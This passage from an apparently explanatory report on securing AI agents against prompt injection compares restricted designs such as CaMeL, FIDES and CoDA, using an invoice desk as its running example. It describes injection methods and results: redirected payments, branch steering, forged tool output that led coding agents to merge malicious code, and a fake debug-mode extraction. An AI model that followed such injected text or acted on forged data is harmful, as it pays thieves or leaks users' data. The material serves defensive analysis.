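The model can write a program with loops and conditions instead of a list of calls. The program calls tools and passes untrusted text to models that have no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this as an extreme form of the dual-model pattern. For the schedule request, the program would read the calendar, have a model format the entries and email the result to John Doe. As with the simpler plan, a malicious calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient.

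Conditions make a program more flexible than a plain list. An invoice program could pay when the amount matches and otherwise email the employee who placed the order. But when a condition depends on the invoice's contents, the supplier can influence which branch runs. The program also can't handle a case its author never thought of, such as a supplier asking for a payment to be split between two subsidiaries.

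### Context minimisation

This pattern deals with hostile text in the user's own request, whether the user wrote it or pasted it in by accident. Software deletes text from the model's context once the model no longer needs it. In the example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to produce a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the query results.

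The invoice desk could use this design to answer suppliers who ask when they will be paid. The model that writes the reply would see only the payment date from the company's records, so a supplier couldn't make it promise early payment. But the supplier's text still shapes the query, so the code has to limit every query to that supplier's own records.

Injected text can also remain in a summary after the software deletes the original text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot in which a model summarises a patient's symptoms, a doctor gives a diagnosis and a model explains it to the patient. If the summary stays in context, it may contain part of an injection. If the software deletes the summary too, the explanation can't take account of what the patient said.

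### The patterns on the invoice desk

| Pattern | Use on the invoice desk | What an injection can't do | What it can still do | What the desk can't handle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | Send each email to one of three queues | Cause any action off the list | Choose the queue | Anything that requires extracting values |
| Plan-then-execute | Read, look up the order, pay | Add or reorder steps | Change any value the plan leaves open | Questions that an invoice raises |
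| Map-reduce | One extraction call per email, then code | Affect other suppliers' invoices | Falsify its own invoice's fields | Emails that refer to other emails |
| Dual model | Pay an invoice a clerk asks about | Reach the model that has the tools | Supply a false account or amount | "Do what the supplier asks" |
| Code-then-execute | A program with a branch for mismatches | Add a branch | Supply false values and influence the branch | Cases without a branch |
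| Context minimisation | Answer suppliers' payment queries | Speak directly to the model that writes the reply | Shape the database query | Replies that respond to details in the question |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because they don't expect any single one to be enough. In every row of the table, the attacker keeps some control over values, so the payment is only as safe as the checks on them. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to add such checks.

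### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind, fixes a flaw they found in the dual-model pattern. In their example, which Willison reproduces, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model looks for the address. But an attacker has planted text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step runs as planned.

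CaMeL handles a request as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a second model that has no tools. The program can specify the format of the answer, such as an email address.
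4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values keeps their history.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

For an invoice, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_email(next_unread)
amount  = extract("What is the total?", invoice)
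account = extract("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

In the dual-model pattern, this program pays whoever the invoice names. In CaMeL, the interpreter records that `account` came from an email. If the policy allows payments only to accounts from the company's own records, the interpreter stops at the last line. This prevents the payment even though the planning model wrote a bad program and the extraction model may have been fooled.

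When the interpreter asks the user instead, the guarantee depends on what the user approves. Dongol compares two versions of an agent that emails replies after a person approves them. In one, each approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. An injection can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply the person wanted. In the other, the person approves the exact contents, so an injected email gets through only if it is identical to the approved one. A clerk at the invoice desk should therefore approve "$1,840 to this account" rather than "the next payment".

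### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduces FIDES, a system from a team at Microsoft. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it.

When the system computes a new value from several others, the new value's label carries every restriction from the originals. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ann, Ben and Cara are allowed to read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara are allowed to read a summary of both. A model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because the system can't tell precisely which parts of the prompt affected the answer. So in an open-ended agent, one supplier's email would make everything the model requests from then on untrusted.

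Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy. The paper gives two basic rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of action and all its inputs are trusted.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second rule doesn't prevent an injection from influencing the agent, but it does limit the leak that results.

Like the dual-model pattern, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables to keep the planning model's context trusted. It stores only results that would make the context's label more restrictive, so trusted results still enter the context directly. Unlike CaMeL's planner, FIDES's planner chooses its calls one at a time and can open a variable if it needs the contents. Opening one makes the context untrusted, and the first rule then blocks consequential actions.

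FIDES would label the account number untrusted even if the invoice desk took it from its own records. The code looks up the number using the supplier's name, which is untrusted because it comes from an email, and FIDES gives a tool's result the labels of its inputs. Strictly applied, the first rule would then block every payment that starts with an email, including legitimate ones.

This strictness is warranted because the sender can influence which supplier the company pays. But the sender can pick only from suppliers the company has already approved, so the company may decide to accept that influence, especially if code also checks the purchase order. Somebody then has to write that exception into the policy, and the desk's security depends on whether they were right to allow it.

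A person can also make exceptions during a run. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extend FIDES so that the agent can ask a user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. In their example, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately. But if the user overlooks a malicious item, the agent will treat that item as trusted too.

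### What a typed field can carry

Developers can limit an attacker's influence by restricting the format of the data passed between steps. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* recommends structured outputs, such as fixed sets of options and required fields. These outputs remove the free text that an attacker could use to pass instructions to a later step.

FIDES includes the type of a value in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes/no answer carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than a piece of text. The difference is large. A field with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits:

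| Field on the invoice desk | Possible values | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the goods match the order? (yes/no) | 2 | 1 bit |
| Supplier, from a list of 400 | 400 | about 9 bits |
| Amount below $100,000, in cents | 10 million | about 23 bits |
| Note of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 bits |

The last row assumes 95 printable characters. A yes/no answer can't contain an instruction for the next model to forward confidential files, and neither can an amount if software limits its length. A 200-character note is long enough to contain that instruction.

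A record can pass every format check and still contain an injection. If the extraction step returns a supplier, an amount and a free-text field called "notes", the injection could be in the notes. The company could delete that field, or show it only to people. When free text is unavoidable, a strict format can at least reduce the amount of it. For a coding agent that has to use unfamiliar software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a quarantined model reduce the documentation to a list of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters.

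Capacity measures how much of an instruction can get through, not how much damage a false value can do. If the workflow pays as soon as a model answers "yes" to whether the goods match, one wrong bit could release $50,000. A false amount carries 23 times as much information but does no harm if code compares it with the purchase order. Small types are useful mainly because people can review them. A reviewer can consider what happens after "yes" and after "no", and code can check whether a number is in range, but nobody can review every possible note.

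FIDES uses types to permit some actions that its first rule would block. For example, a user might ask the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event. A quarantined model returns yes or no to the planner, depending on whether there is a request, and if yes, extracts the details in a set format. A policy can allow this because the untrusted text contributes only one bit to the decision to create an event. The details in the event can still be false. OpenAI says structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but don't fully remove it.

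### What "provable" assumes

Kolluri and colleagues write that information-flow policies "provably eliminate" prompt injection when people label the data appropriately and specify the policies correctly. They also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. The other designs depend on similar conditions, and each condition can fail at an invoice desk.

The first condition is that the user's request can be trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a critique from a security company, objects that CaMeL treats the user's opening message as harmless, although an attacker could trick the user into including something malicious. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into the request and adds "please deal with this", the planning model reads any instructions an attacker put in the email as part of the trusted request, and may write a program that follows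 them. A fixed workflow avoids this problem because nobody types a request when it runs and no model plans its steps.

Even when the request is honest, the planner may leave out the purchase-order check. Dongol's proofs would still hold, because they cover only what an injection adds to a plan, not whether the planner is correct.

The second condition is that the labels and policies are correct. One of the tests of FIDES shows how a label can be wrong. The researchers labeled the data in the AgentDojo benchmark by marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the subject line, which was untrusted. The policy allowed this because the amount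 was labeled trusted. But in a real bank, someone who sends the user money chooses the amount as well as the subject line, and could send a large amount to trigger the password change.

Policies also take work to write and maintain. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden in a passage that Willison quotes, along with the risk that people who get too many approval requests will start approving everything. Willison adds that he has trouble with such policies himself, even after two decades in application security. According to Tallam and Miller, each tool in CaMeL has its own policy, so an organisation with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated or inconsistent rules. Policies are easier to manage for an invoice desk because it has only a few tools and does the same job every day.

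The third condition is that the enforcement code works. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL lacks a formal proof that its interpreter and policy checks behave as intended, and they recommend constructing one. Dongol has done something similar for a simplified model of agents, in about 31,600 lines that a computer has checked. Those proofs apply to a real system only if it meets seven assumptions, which include the following:

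- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Starting a new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content.
- Attackers can't write to sources that the system treats as trusted.

Dongol notes that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders fails the last of these. A company's supplier records would also fail it if suppliers could change their own bank details through a web page and a thief used a stolen password to do so. The payment code would then send money to the thief's account, even though it took the account number from the approved source as the policy requires.

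A proof's guarantee also depends on how it defines security. Dongol compares an agent with an identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text, and counts the first as secure if anything it leaks could also leak from the second. For example, a user may have authorised an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that says "send your calendar" then gains the attacker nothing, because a meeting request would have worked too. If the email also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, that counts as a leak.

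This definition covers disclosures of data. Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, which can include fraudulent payments. An invoice system could therefore satisfy the theorem and still pay a thief unless a separate check protects the payment.

The proofs have gaps even as guarantees about secrecy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number. The program never sends the number, but anyone with the website's access log can find it by counting the visits. Such leaks matter less to the invoice desk than a false account number, but a supplier who is paid instantly for a $9,900 invoice and two days late for a $10,100 one can guess that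 the company's approval limit lies between the two.

### Why the guarantee about data is weaker

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) concludes that separating the planner from untrusted content protects control flow but not data flow. Data flow here includes both the inputs to tool calls and the values that decide which branch the plan takes.

The control-flow guarantee is strong because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If the invoice program has no step that changes bank details, no wording in an email can make it change them. A reviewer can confirm this from the program without knowing how the model behaves.

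However, the guarantee becomes less useful as a plan gets more branches. Untrusted content can't add a branch, but it may be able to cause a false reading that selects an existing one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their system operates a computer through its screen, so its planner has to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages it can't see in advance. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The extra branches give an attacker more routes to aim for and a reviewer more to check. The invoice workflow, by contrast, has only one path that ends in a payment.

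Protecting the data requires a policy for each important value, and checking a call against that policy requires knowing what the call does. This is fairly easy for a payment tool that takes an account and an amount. It is much harder for an agent that clicks on a screen, because a click at the same position could log in on one page and delete a file on another. Foerster and colleagues argue that defences for such agents will therefore have to rely on probabilities. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers by clicking through its bank's website gives up the policy check that a payment tool would allow, even if the steps are fixed.

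*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that tries to restore some of that protection by watching the requests an agent sends to websites and tools. Before the run, COBRA commits to a branching plan and attaches data constraints to its branches. It then blocks any route outside the plan and enforces the constraints on the route the agent takes. On the invoice desk, the branch for a matching invoice could permit one payment up to the amount of the purchase order, and the branch for a mismatch could permit none.

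The database can also enforce rules about data, outside the agent. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, object that the six patterns restrict agents to database queries developers prepared in advance. They would rather let agents write their own queries and have the database refuse forbidden results. In one example, a new user's status may change to "verified" only if it was previously "created", whichever program requests the change. They suggest similar rules for paying invoices.

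A company could use this to stop any agent, even an open-ended one, from marking an invoice as paid before marking it as matched. But the rule controls only the order of the changes, so an agent influenced by an attacker could mark the invoice as matched without checking it, then mark it as paid. To prevent that, the company would have to allow only the code that performs the purchase-order check to mark invoices as matched.

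## Experiments on whether restriction stops agents being hijacked

A proof that injected text can't add a step holds only under its assumptions. Experiments can test whether a working system stops real attacks and measure how often those attacks would succeed without the restriction. Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark from Debenedetti and colleagues, so its design affects how much we can conclude from them.

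### What AgentDojo measures

Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal within each of its four environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 test cases. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases in total, and a later version has 949 test cases.

The testers plant the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will look. They can work out where it will look from the correct sequence of tool calls that comes with each user task. They judge the outcome with code instead of a language model, because an injection that hijacked the agent might also hijack the model judging it.

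The standard attack in these experiments is a template instructing the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. In 2024, attacks like this succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. Adding a second model to detect injections lowered the rate to 8%. At the time, no model could solve more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack.

### How often attacks work on open-ended agents

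If injection templates rarely work on ordinary agents, a restricted design that stops them all hasn't achieved much. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) therefore introduces a stronger attack, AutoInject, in which a small language model learns to write injections by trial and error. Almost all its early attempts fail, so it can't learn enough from successes alone. A second model compares each attempt with the best so far and judges which is closer to working. AutoInject gets up to 260 attempts for each pair of user task and attacker goal.

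| Model | Best template | AutoInject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (bank tasks only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

The comparison favours AutoInject because it can keep revising its text, while a template is fixed. But real attackers can revise too. The templates never succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, but AutoInject succeeded in about 22% of cases.

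The user may not notice an attack. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under AutoInject's attacks, compared with 80% without an attack, because Chen and colleagues also rewarded AutoInject when the agent finished the user's task. An outside attacker usually couldn't tell whether the agent had finished that task, but could practise on their own copy of the agent.

These are mostly small or older models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) also tested a larger one, GPT-5. In the attack, GPT-5 wrote injections, read the target's response and a score out of ten, and revised the most promising versions. Over 80 pairs of tasks and goals, this succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% of the time against GPT-5 itself. The paper also reports 30% for GPT-5 when the attacker gets four independent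 attempts. Four attempts with a 5% success rate each can't produce more than 20%, so the two figures can't be averages over the same attempts.

Developing attacks on a weak model doesn't seem to help much against a strong one. Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5. In the public competition described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones, while attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

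*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested newer agents on office work. When the user simply asked for something malicious, every agent refused every time. Optimised injections in outside content often succeeded against several agents, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the researchers had developed the attacks against a different system.

Claude Opus 5 does much better, with 0.2% of hijacking attempts succeeding in the Gray Swan tests discussed earlier. A company using a weak model therefore has much more to gain from restricting its agent than a company using one of the best models.

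### CaMeL and CoDA

CaMeL commits to a program before it reads untrusted content and checks where values came from before each tool call. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, summarises its AgentDojo result as solving most tasks with provable security but losing some utility. The security is provable only under the assumptions discussed in the previous section. Tallam and Miller expect CaMeL to hold up better against unfamiliar injections than filters that look for suspicious text, but they base this prediction on its design, not on measurements.

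*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser restriction against adaptive attacks. The system, CoDA, lets the agent choose its next action at every turn, but a policy for each task limits which tools it can call and what it can put in sensitive fields, such as the recipient of a payment.

CoDA uses diffusion language models, which draft a whole stretch of text and refine it over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. At each step, software finds the tool names and sensitive fields in the draft and suppresses any value the policy forbids. If the policy allows a report to go only to Alice, a draft addressed to Eve is corrected before it becomes a tool call.

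In one of the bank cases, the user asked the agent to update their address from a letter. The letter contained the new address, followed by an instruction to redirect a recurring payment to another account. Without restrictions, the agent did both, but under CoDA it changed only the address.

The adaptive attacker gets up to 100 attempts per case. After each one, a model reads the transcript and explains why the attack failed, and the attacker rewrites the best versions. The attacker isn't shown the policy. The table gives attack success rates for the model DiffusionGemma:

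| Environment | No policy, template attack | No policy, adaptive attack | Policy written by a model, adaptive attack | Policy revised by people, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 7.5% | 77.8% | 9.0% to 12.5% | 0% |
| Slack | 5.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 0% | 74.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Workspace | 0.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who tested only the templates in the first two columns would have wrongly concluded that the unrestricted travel agent was already safe.

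Under adaptive attack, the human-revised policies raised utility on travel tasks from 25% to 69%, because the unrestricted agent was so often hijacked before it could finish. Utility rose slightly on Slack and workspace tasks and fell from 54% to 44% on banking tasks. Under the weaker template attacks, where there was less hijacking to prevent, the same policies lowered utility on all tasks except travel.

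#### What the 0% assumes

Cardei and colleagues call the human-revised policies "oracle" policies. For each user task, they revised a language model's draft over several rounds, with people checking the result. They worked from the user's request, the tool descriptions and their knowledge of how the restrictions work, and didn't tailor policies to particular injections. However, they treat policies refined with the help of development tests as an upper bound on performance rather than a deployable method.

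So the 0% result depends on somebody knowing the exact request in advance, having time to work out which tools and values it needs, and getting this right. Those steps are most of the work. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still steer the agent among the actions a sound policy allows. A score of 0% means that those actions could not achieve any of AgentDojo's attacker goals.

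A general assistant that gets new requests all day can't meet this condition. For such assistants, Cardei and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each write a policy from the user's request, once and without human review, for roughly one to four cents per policy. These policies stopped every attack in three environments but let through 9% to 12.5% of attacks in the banking environment. A guardrail that relies on a model to recognise injections, the kind of defence the policies were supposed to improve on, let through 6.25% there.

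The bank tasks may be harder because CoDA can't always restrict who gets paid. It takes the permitted recipients of a payment from the user's request, sometimes with help from account records that existed before the run. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number is only in the file, so CoDA has no permitted recipient to enforce. If the policy also allows the payment tool, the agent can then pay anyone. Cardei and colleagues don't break down the successful attacks by cause, so this may explain only some of them. The invoice desk has the same problem, which the fixed workflow solves by paying the account in the supplier records.

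The protection doesn't seem to depend much on diffusion. When Cardei and colleagues applied the human-revised policies only to the finished draft, attackers still failed in three environments and succeeded in 1.6% of cases on Slack. But utility on the bank tasks fell to zero, so enforcing the policy during drafting seems mainly to help the agent finish its work. A company using an ordinary model might get similar protection by checking each tool call and letting the model retry after a refusal, although this experiment didn't test that.

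### Limiting the number of steps

A much cheaper restriction is to stop an agent after a set number of turns. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 20 scenarios, including looking up a calendar and summarising a financial report. When the injection was in the first tool result, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 scenarios with a limit of three turns, 12 with a limit of five and 13 with a limit of seven. (A summary chart in the paper gives 10% for the three-turn limit, but the detailed results and the text give 60%.)

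The limit on turns made no difference because the attack was short. In one scenario, the agent reads an email thread that contains an instruction to copy financial data to a competitor, and then sends the email. That takes two turns, and the agent needs at least two turns to do its legitimate job.

The position of the injection mattered more. The attack's success rate fell to 20% when the injection was in the second tool result and 10% when it was in the third, mostly because the agent had often finished before reaching it. With the injection in the second result, 13 of the 20 runs ended before the agent read it. An agent that has to read every invoice wouldn't get this protection.

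Every scenario in the study has a sequence of three tools, so even the lowest limit barely constrained the agent. In a run that handles forty invoices, a limit might cap the number of fraudulent payments, but it would also cap legitimate ones. With only 20 scenarios, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from 39% to 78%. Rashidi varied the limit only for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested with a limit of five turns, never followed an injection. However, in 9 of the 20 scenarios that placed the injection in the first tool result, it called no tools and so never saw the injection.

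Still, the result fits the distinction between limiting how much an agent does and limiting what it can do. An agent limited to three turns can make a fraudulent payment in its second turn if it has access to the payment system.

### Two designs for the same job

In September 2025, the AI security company Lakera tested two mock car-buying agents. In one, a model received instructions and decided what to do. In the other, the model chose which of several predefined processes to start, and the process controlled each step. This is the closest direct comparison between an open-ended agent and a procedure that people wrote in advance for the same job, which AgentDojo doesn't include. Rasa, which sells the second design, published the results.

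In *Why AI Agent Architecture Matters More Than You Think*, Goerz (2025) reports that the prompt-driven agent had high-severity findings in all seven risk categories. The process-based agent had no high-severity findings, one medium-severity finding for prompt injection, and low-severity findings in three other categories. In one attack, the testers invoked a made-up debug mode and told the agent to output its whole conversation history. The prompt-driven agent disclosed its tool descriptions, while the process-based agent responded by offering to help find a car.

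The difference is large, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from fixing the steps. Several categories test what the agent says, such as whether it swears or reproduces song lyrics, and an agent that replies from templates will do better on those even if its steps are not fixed. Goerz traces the medium-severity finding to an optional component that uses a model to reword the templates, which suggests that restricting the text mattered a lot. In another category, the testers stalled the prompt-driven agent for 45 seconds and blocked all its users, but this may have more to do with how the agent was hosted than with whether its steps were fixed.

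Goerz also reports severity ratings but not attack success rates, the number of attempts, or how often each agent completed a legitimate task. In the attacks Goerz describes, the attacker is the person typing into the chat. At an invoice desk, a trusted clerk gives the instructions and a stranger writes the emails, so the test is better evidence about customer service bots than about invoice agents.

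#### A comparison in a medical application

Kearns, who works outside the companies that sell these designs, ran a comparison using an application that writes hospital reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. Kearns works for a partner of Mendix, whose platform runs the application, but neither company funded the study.

In the baseline, one agent has every tool and all the data. The redesign splits the job among four agents. One is a router, which decides which of the other three are needed without seeing patient data. Each of those three handles one part of the report. Software blocks agents from using any tool that isn't on their list. The models still make some choices, so the redesign is less rigid than the fixed invoice workflow, but each agent has much less freedom than the baseline agent.

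Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each route into the system and ran them on five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The redesign lowered the attack success rate from 31% to 10% when the injected text was in reference records that the system retrieves, and from 42% to 25% when it was in the patient's clinical notes. Attacks by a third route, in which a logged-in user altered the prompt on its way to the server, succeeded 59% of the time on the baseline. The redesign removed this route by building prompts on the server, an ordinary web security measure that would have worked for the single agent too.

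The improvement depended on the attacker's goal. For goals unrelated to writing the report, such as disclosing data, successful attacks fell from 26 of 120 attempts to 3. Most of the attacks that still worked changed the Covid result in an otherwise normal report.

The study also gives some direct evidence about tool filtering, or allowing an agent only the tools it needs. Attacks meant to trigger unintended tool calls succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts on the baseline and in none on the redesign. In six of those seven cases, the redesign's logs show that the model still attempted the injected call but the software blocked it.

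But tool filtering accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Across the two routes that Kearns tested on both designs, 43 attacks worked on the baseline and failed on the redesign. Tool filtering accounts for six of these, and a filter that screened incoming text accounts for at most another six. Kearns can't attribute the other 31 to any particular change, because the redesign changed so much at once.

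The baseline was also unusually insecure. It reused one conversation across requests, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. Kearns suggests next testing a single agent with better security. Without that test, nobody can tell how much splitting up the job contributed. Kearns also wrote the attacks, built the screening filter, scored the results knowing which design produced them, and ran no adaptive attacks. Given how much adaptive attacks changed the results for DiffusionGemma, the 10% and 25% are probably too low for a determined attacker.

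After the redesign, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, though each report took longer. Kearns thinks smaller, more constrained tasks may have helped the models, but the same uncertainty about causes applies here.

### From one run to 50,000

None of these experiments tested a single reviewed procedure over thousands of runs while an attacker studied it. Most of the AgentDojo evidence on restricted agents concerns a plan or policy written for one request, so applying it to a reviewed, repeated workflow needs separate justification.

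A company could save one of CaMeL's programs, have someone review it, and run it again on later invoices. New emails would have no more influence over the program's steps than the emails in the original run did.

The benefit of human review is less certain. The best evidence comes from CoDA's bank tasks, where attackers sometimes beat policies that models wrote once but never beat policies that people had revised. An invoice desk needs only one policy, so having people revise it would be practical. But Cardei and colleagues revised their policies for the same tasks they then tested them on, while a company has to write its procedure for invoices it hasn't seen yet. The revised policies also had lower utility, so some of the added security may have come from blocking legitimate payments.

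Reusing a workflow also gives an attacker more time to learn its rules. The adaptive attacks on DiffusionGemma stopped after 100 attempts on each case, and the attacker faced a new policy whenever the task changed. A supplier dealing with the same workflow all year could work out rules such as the 5% tolerance in the earlier example. AgentDojo's checks test for specific attacker goals, such as money sent to a particular account, and would not flag slightly inflated bills.

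A better test for the invoice desk would compare an open-ended agent with a fixed workflow, using the same model and the restricted payment tool described earlier in both. The same adaptive attacker would then target each for several weeks. If the two were equally hard to steal from, the company could rely on the payment tool for protection against theft and let the agent choose its own steps.

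## Experiments on attacks that survive inside a fixed workflow

An attacker who can't add a step to a workflow can still put a false value into a permitted step, forge a result that a later step trusts, or tamper with the procedure before it runs. The weaker guarantees about data flow discussed earlier allow this. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often such attacks work in open-ended agents, single model calls and plans made for each run. None tested a procedure that people had reviewed and reused, so applying their results to a fixed workflow is an inference.

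### A false value in a permitted step

Injection tests often use attacks unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password when the user asked for a payment. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models refuse such obvious departures but accept small changes that look like part of the task. Their benchmark, NTBench, uses a language model to slightly alter the correct result of each task, creating what they call near-target attacks. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. One attack tries to delay the payment by a day, and another tries to raise it to 51.

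The benchmark has separate tracks for attacks meant to make the result incorrect and attacks meant to do harm, such as causing a financial loss. Each test case gets three attempts and counts as a success if any of them works. Gong and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each model. They also excluded errors the model made without an attack.

They ran the attacks on agents in AgentDojo, the simulated office and bank used in many earlier experiments, and on models answering questions about documents, summarising them or completing code. The table gives success rates within three attempts:

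| Model and test | Unrelated goal | Incorrect near-target | Harmful near-target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AgentDojo | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, AgentDojo | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, documents | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, documents | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |

All seven models in the study followed near-target instructions more often than unrelated ones. The AgentDojo comparison is imperfect, though, because the two kinds of attack have different success criteria. A near-target attack on a tool call succeeds when the agent requests the targeted tool with the targeted values, whereas an unrelated attack has to change the simulated environment. The document tests don't have this problem, since a judge model scored both kinds of attack, and the gap there is larger. Gong and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off and Opus 5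 with it set low, and either model might do better with more reasoning.

The agents ran in the benchmark's standard loop with no extra defences. A fixed workflow would have stopped some of the near-target attacks, because they call a different tool on the same object. In one, the user wants to star a repository and the attacker tries to get it deleted. But a workflow that already contains a payment step wouldn't stop an attacker from changing the payment from 50 to 51.

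The document tests resemble the invoice desk's extraction step more closely, since the model reads one document and returns an answer. On the extraction tasks, incorrect near-target attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.5% against Opus 5. Attacks with unrelated goals succeeded 0.5% and 1.0% of the time. Many of the errors would be worth little to a thief, so the harmful track, where the rates are much lower, is a better guide to the risk of theft.

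An attack can work without an injected instruction if the data contains a false value, such as an attacker's bank account on an invoice. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction in the transaction data changes the total, so the agent sends the colleague the wrong amount. Training models to ignore planted commands does little against such attacks, because the attacker only needs the agent to use a false value.

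### Trusting an earlier step

Each step in a workflow usually relies on the results of earlier steps without checking them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks that exploit this. When a tool fetches an email, it returns a record containing the sender's address, supplied by the mail service, and the message, written by the sender. Ordinary code can identify exactly where the message ends, but a language model reads the whole record as text. If part of the message looks like another record, the model may treat that part as a second email from someone else. It then continues the user's task using the forged data.

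Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three coding agents. The user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was safe. The attacker's description of the change included forged tool output that showed harmless code, as if a tool had already fetched the change. The agents reviewed the fake code and merged the real, malicious code without reading it. They asked the user to confirm the merge, but the reasons they gave relied on the forged output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

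The researchers also added 108 attacks of this kind to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time without extra defences, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. Most defences helped only partly:

| Defence | Success of forged data |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
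| Dual model (CaMeL without policies) | 25.0% |
| Policies on tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict data tracking | 0% |

The filter detected none of the 108 attacks because they contained no suspicious commands. Committing to a plan made little difference because the attacks work within the plan. In the dual-model design, the quarantined model accepted the forged data and passed false values to the planned steps.

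CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Its normal mode, which also has policies, let through 23.1% of attacks. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from values when the quarantined model extracted them, so the policies no longer applied. Tallam and Miller had warned that nobody had proved CaMeL's enforcement code correct.

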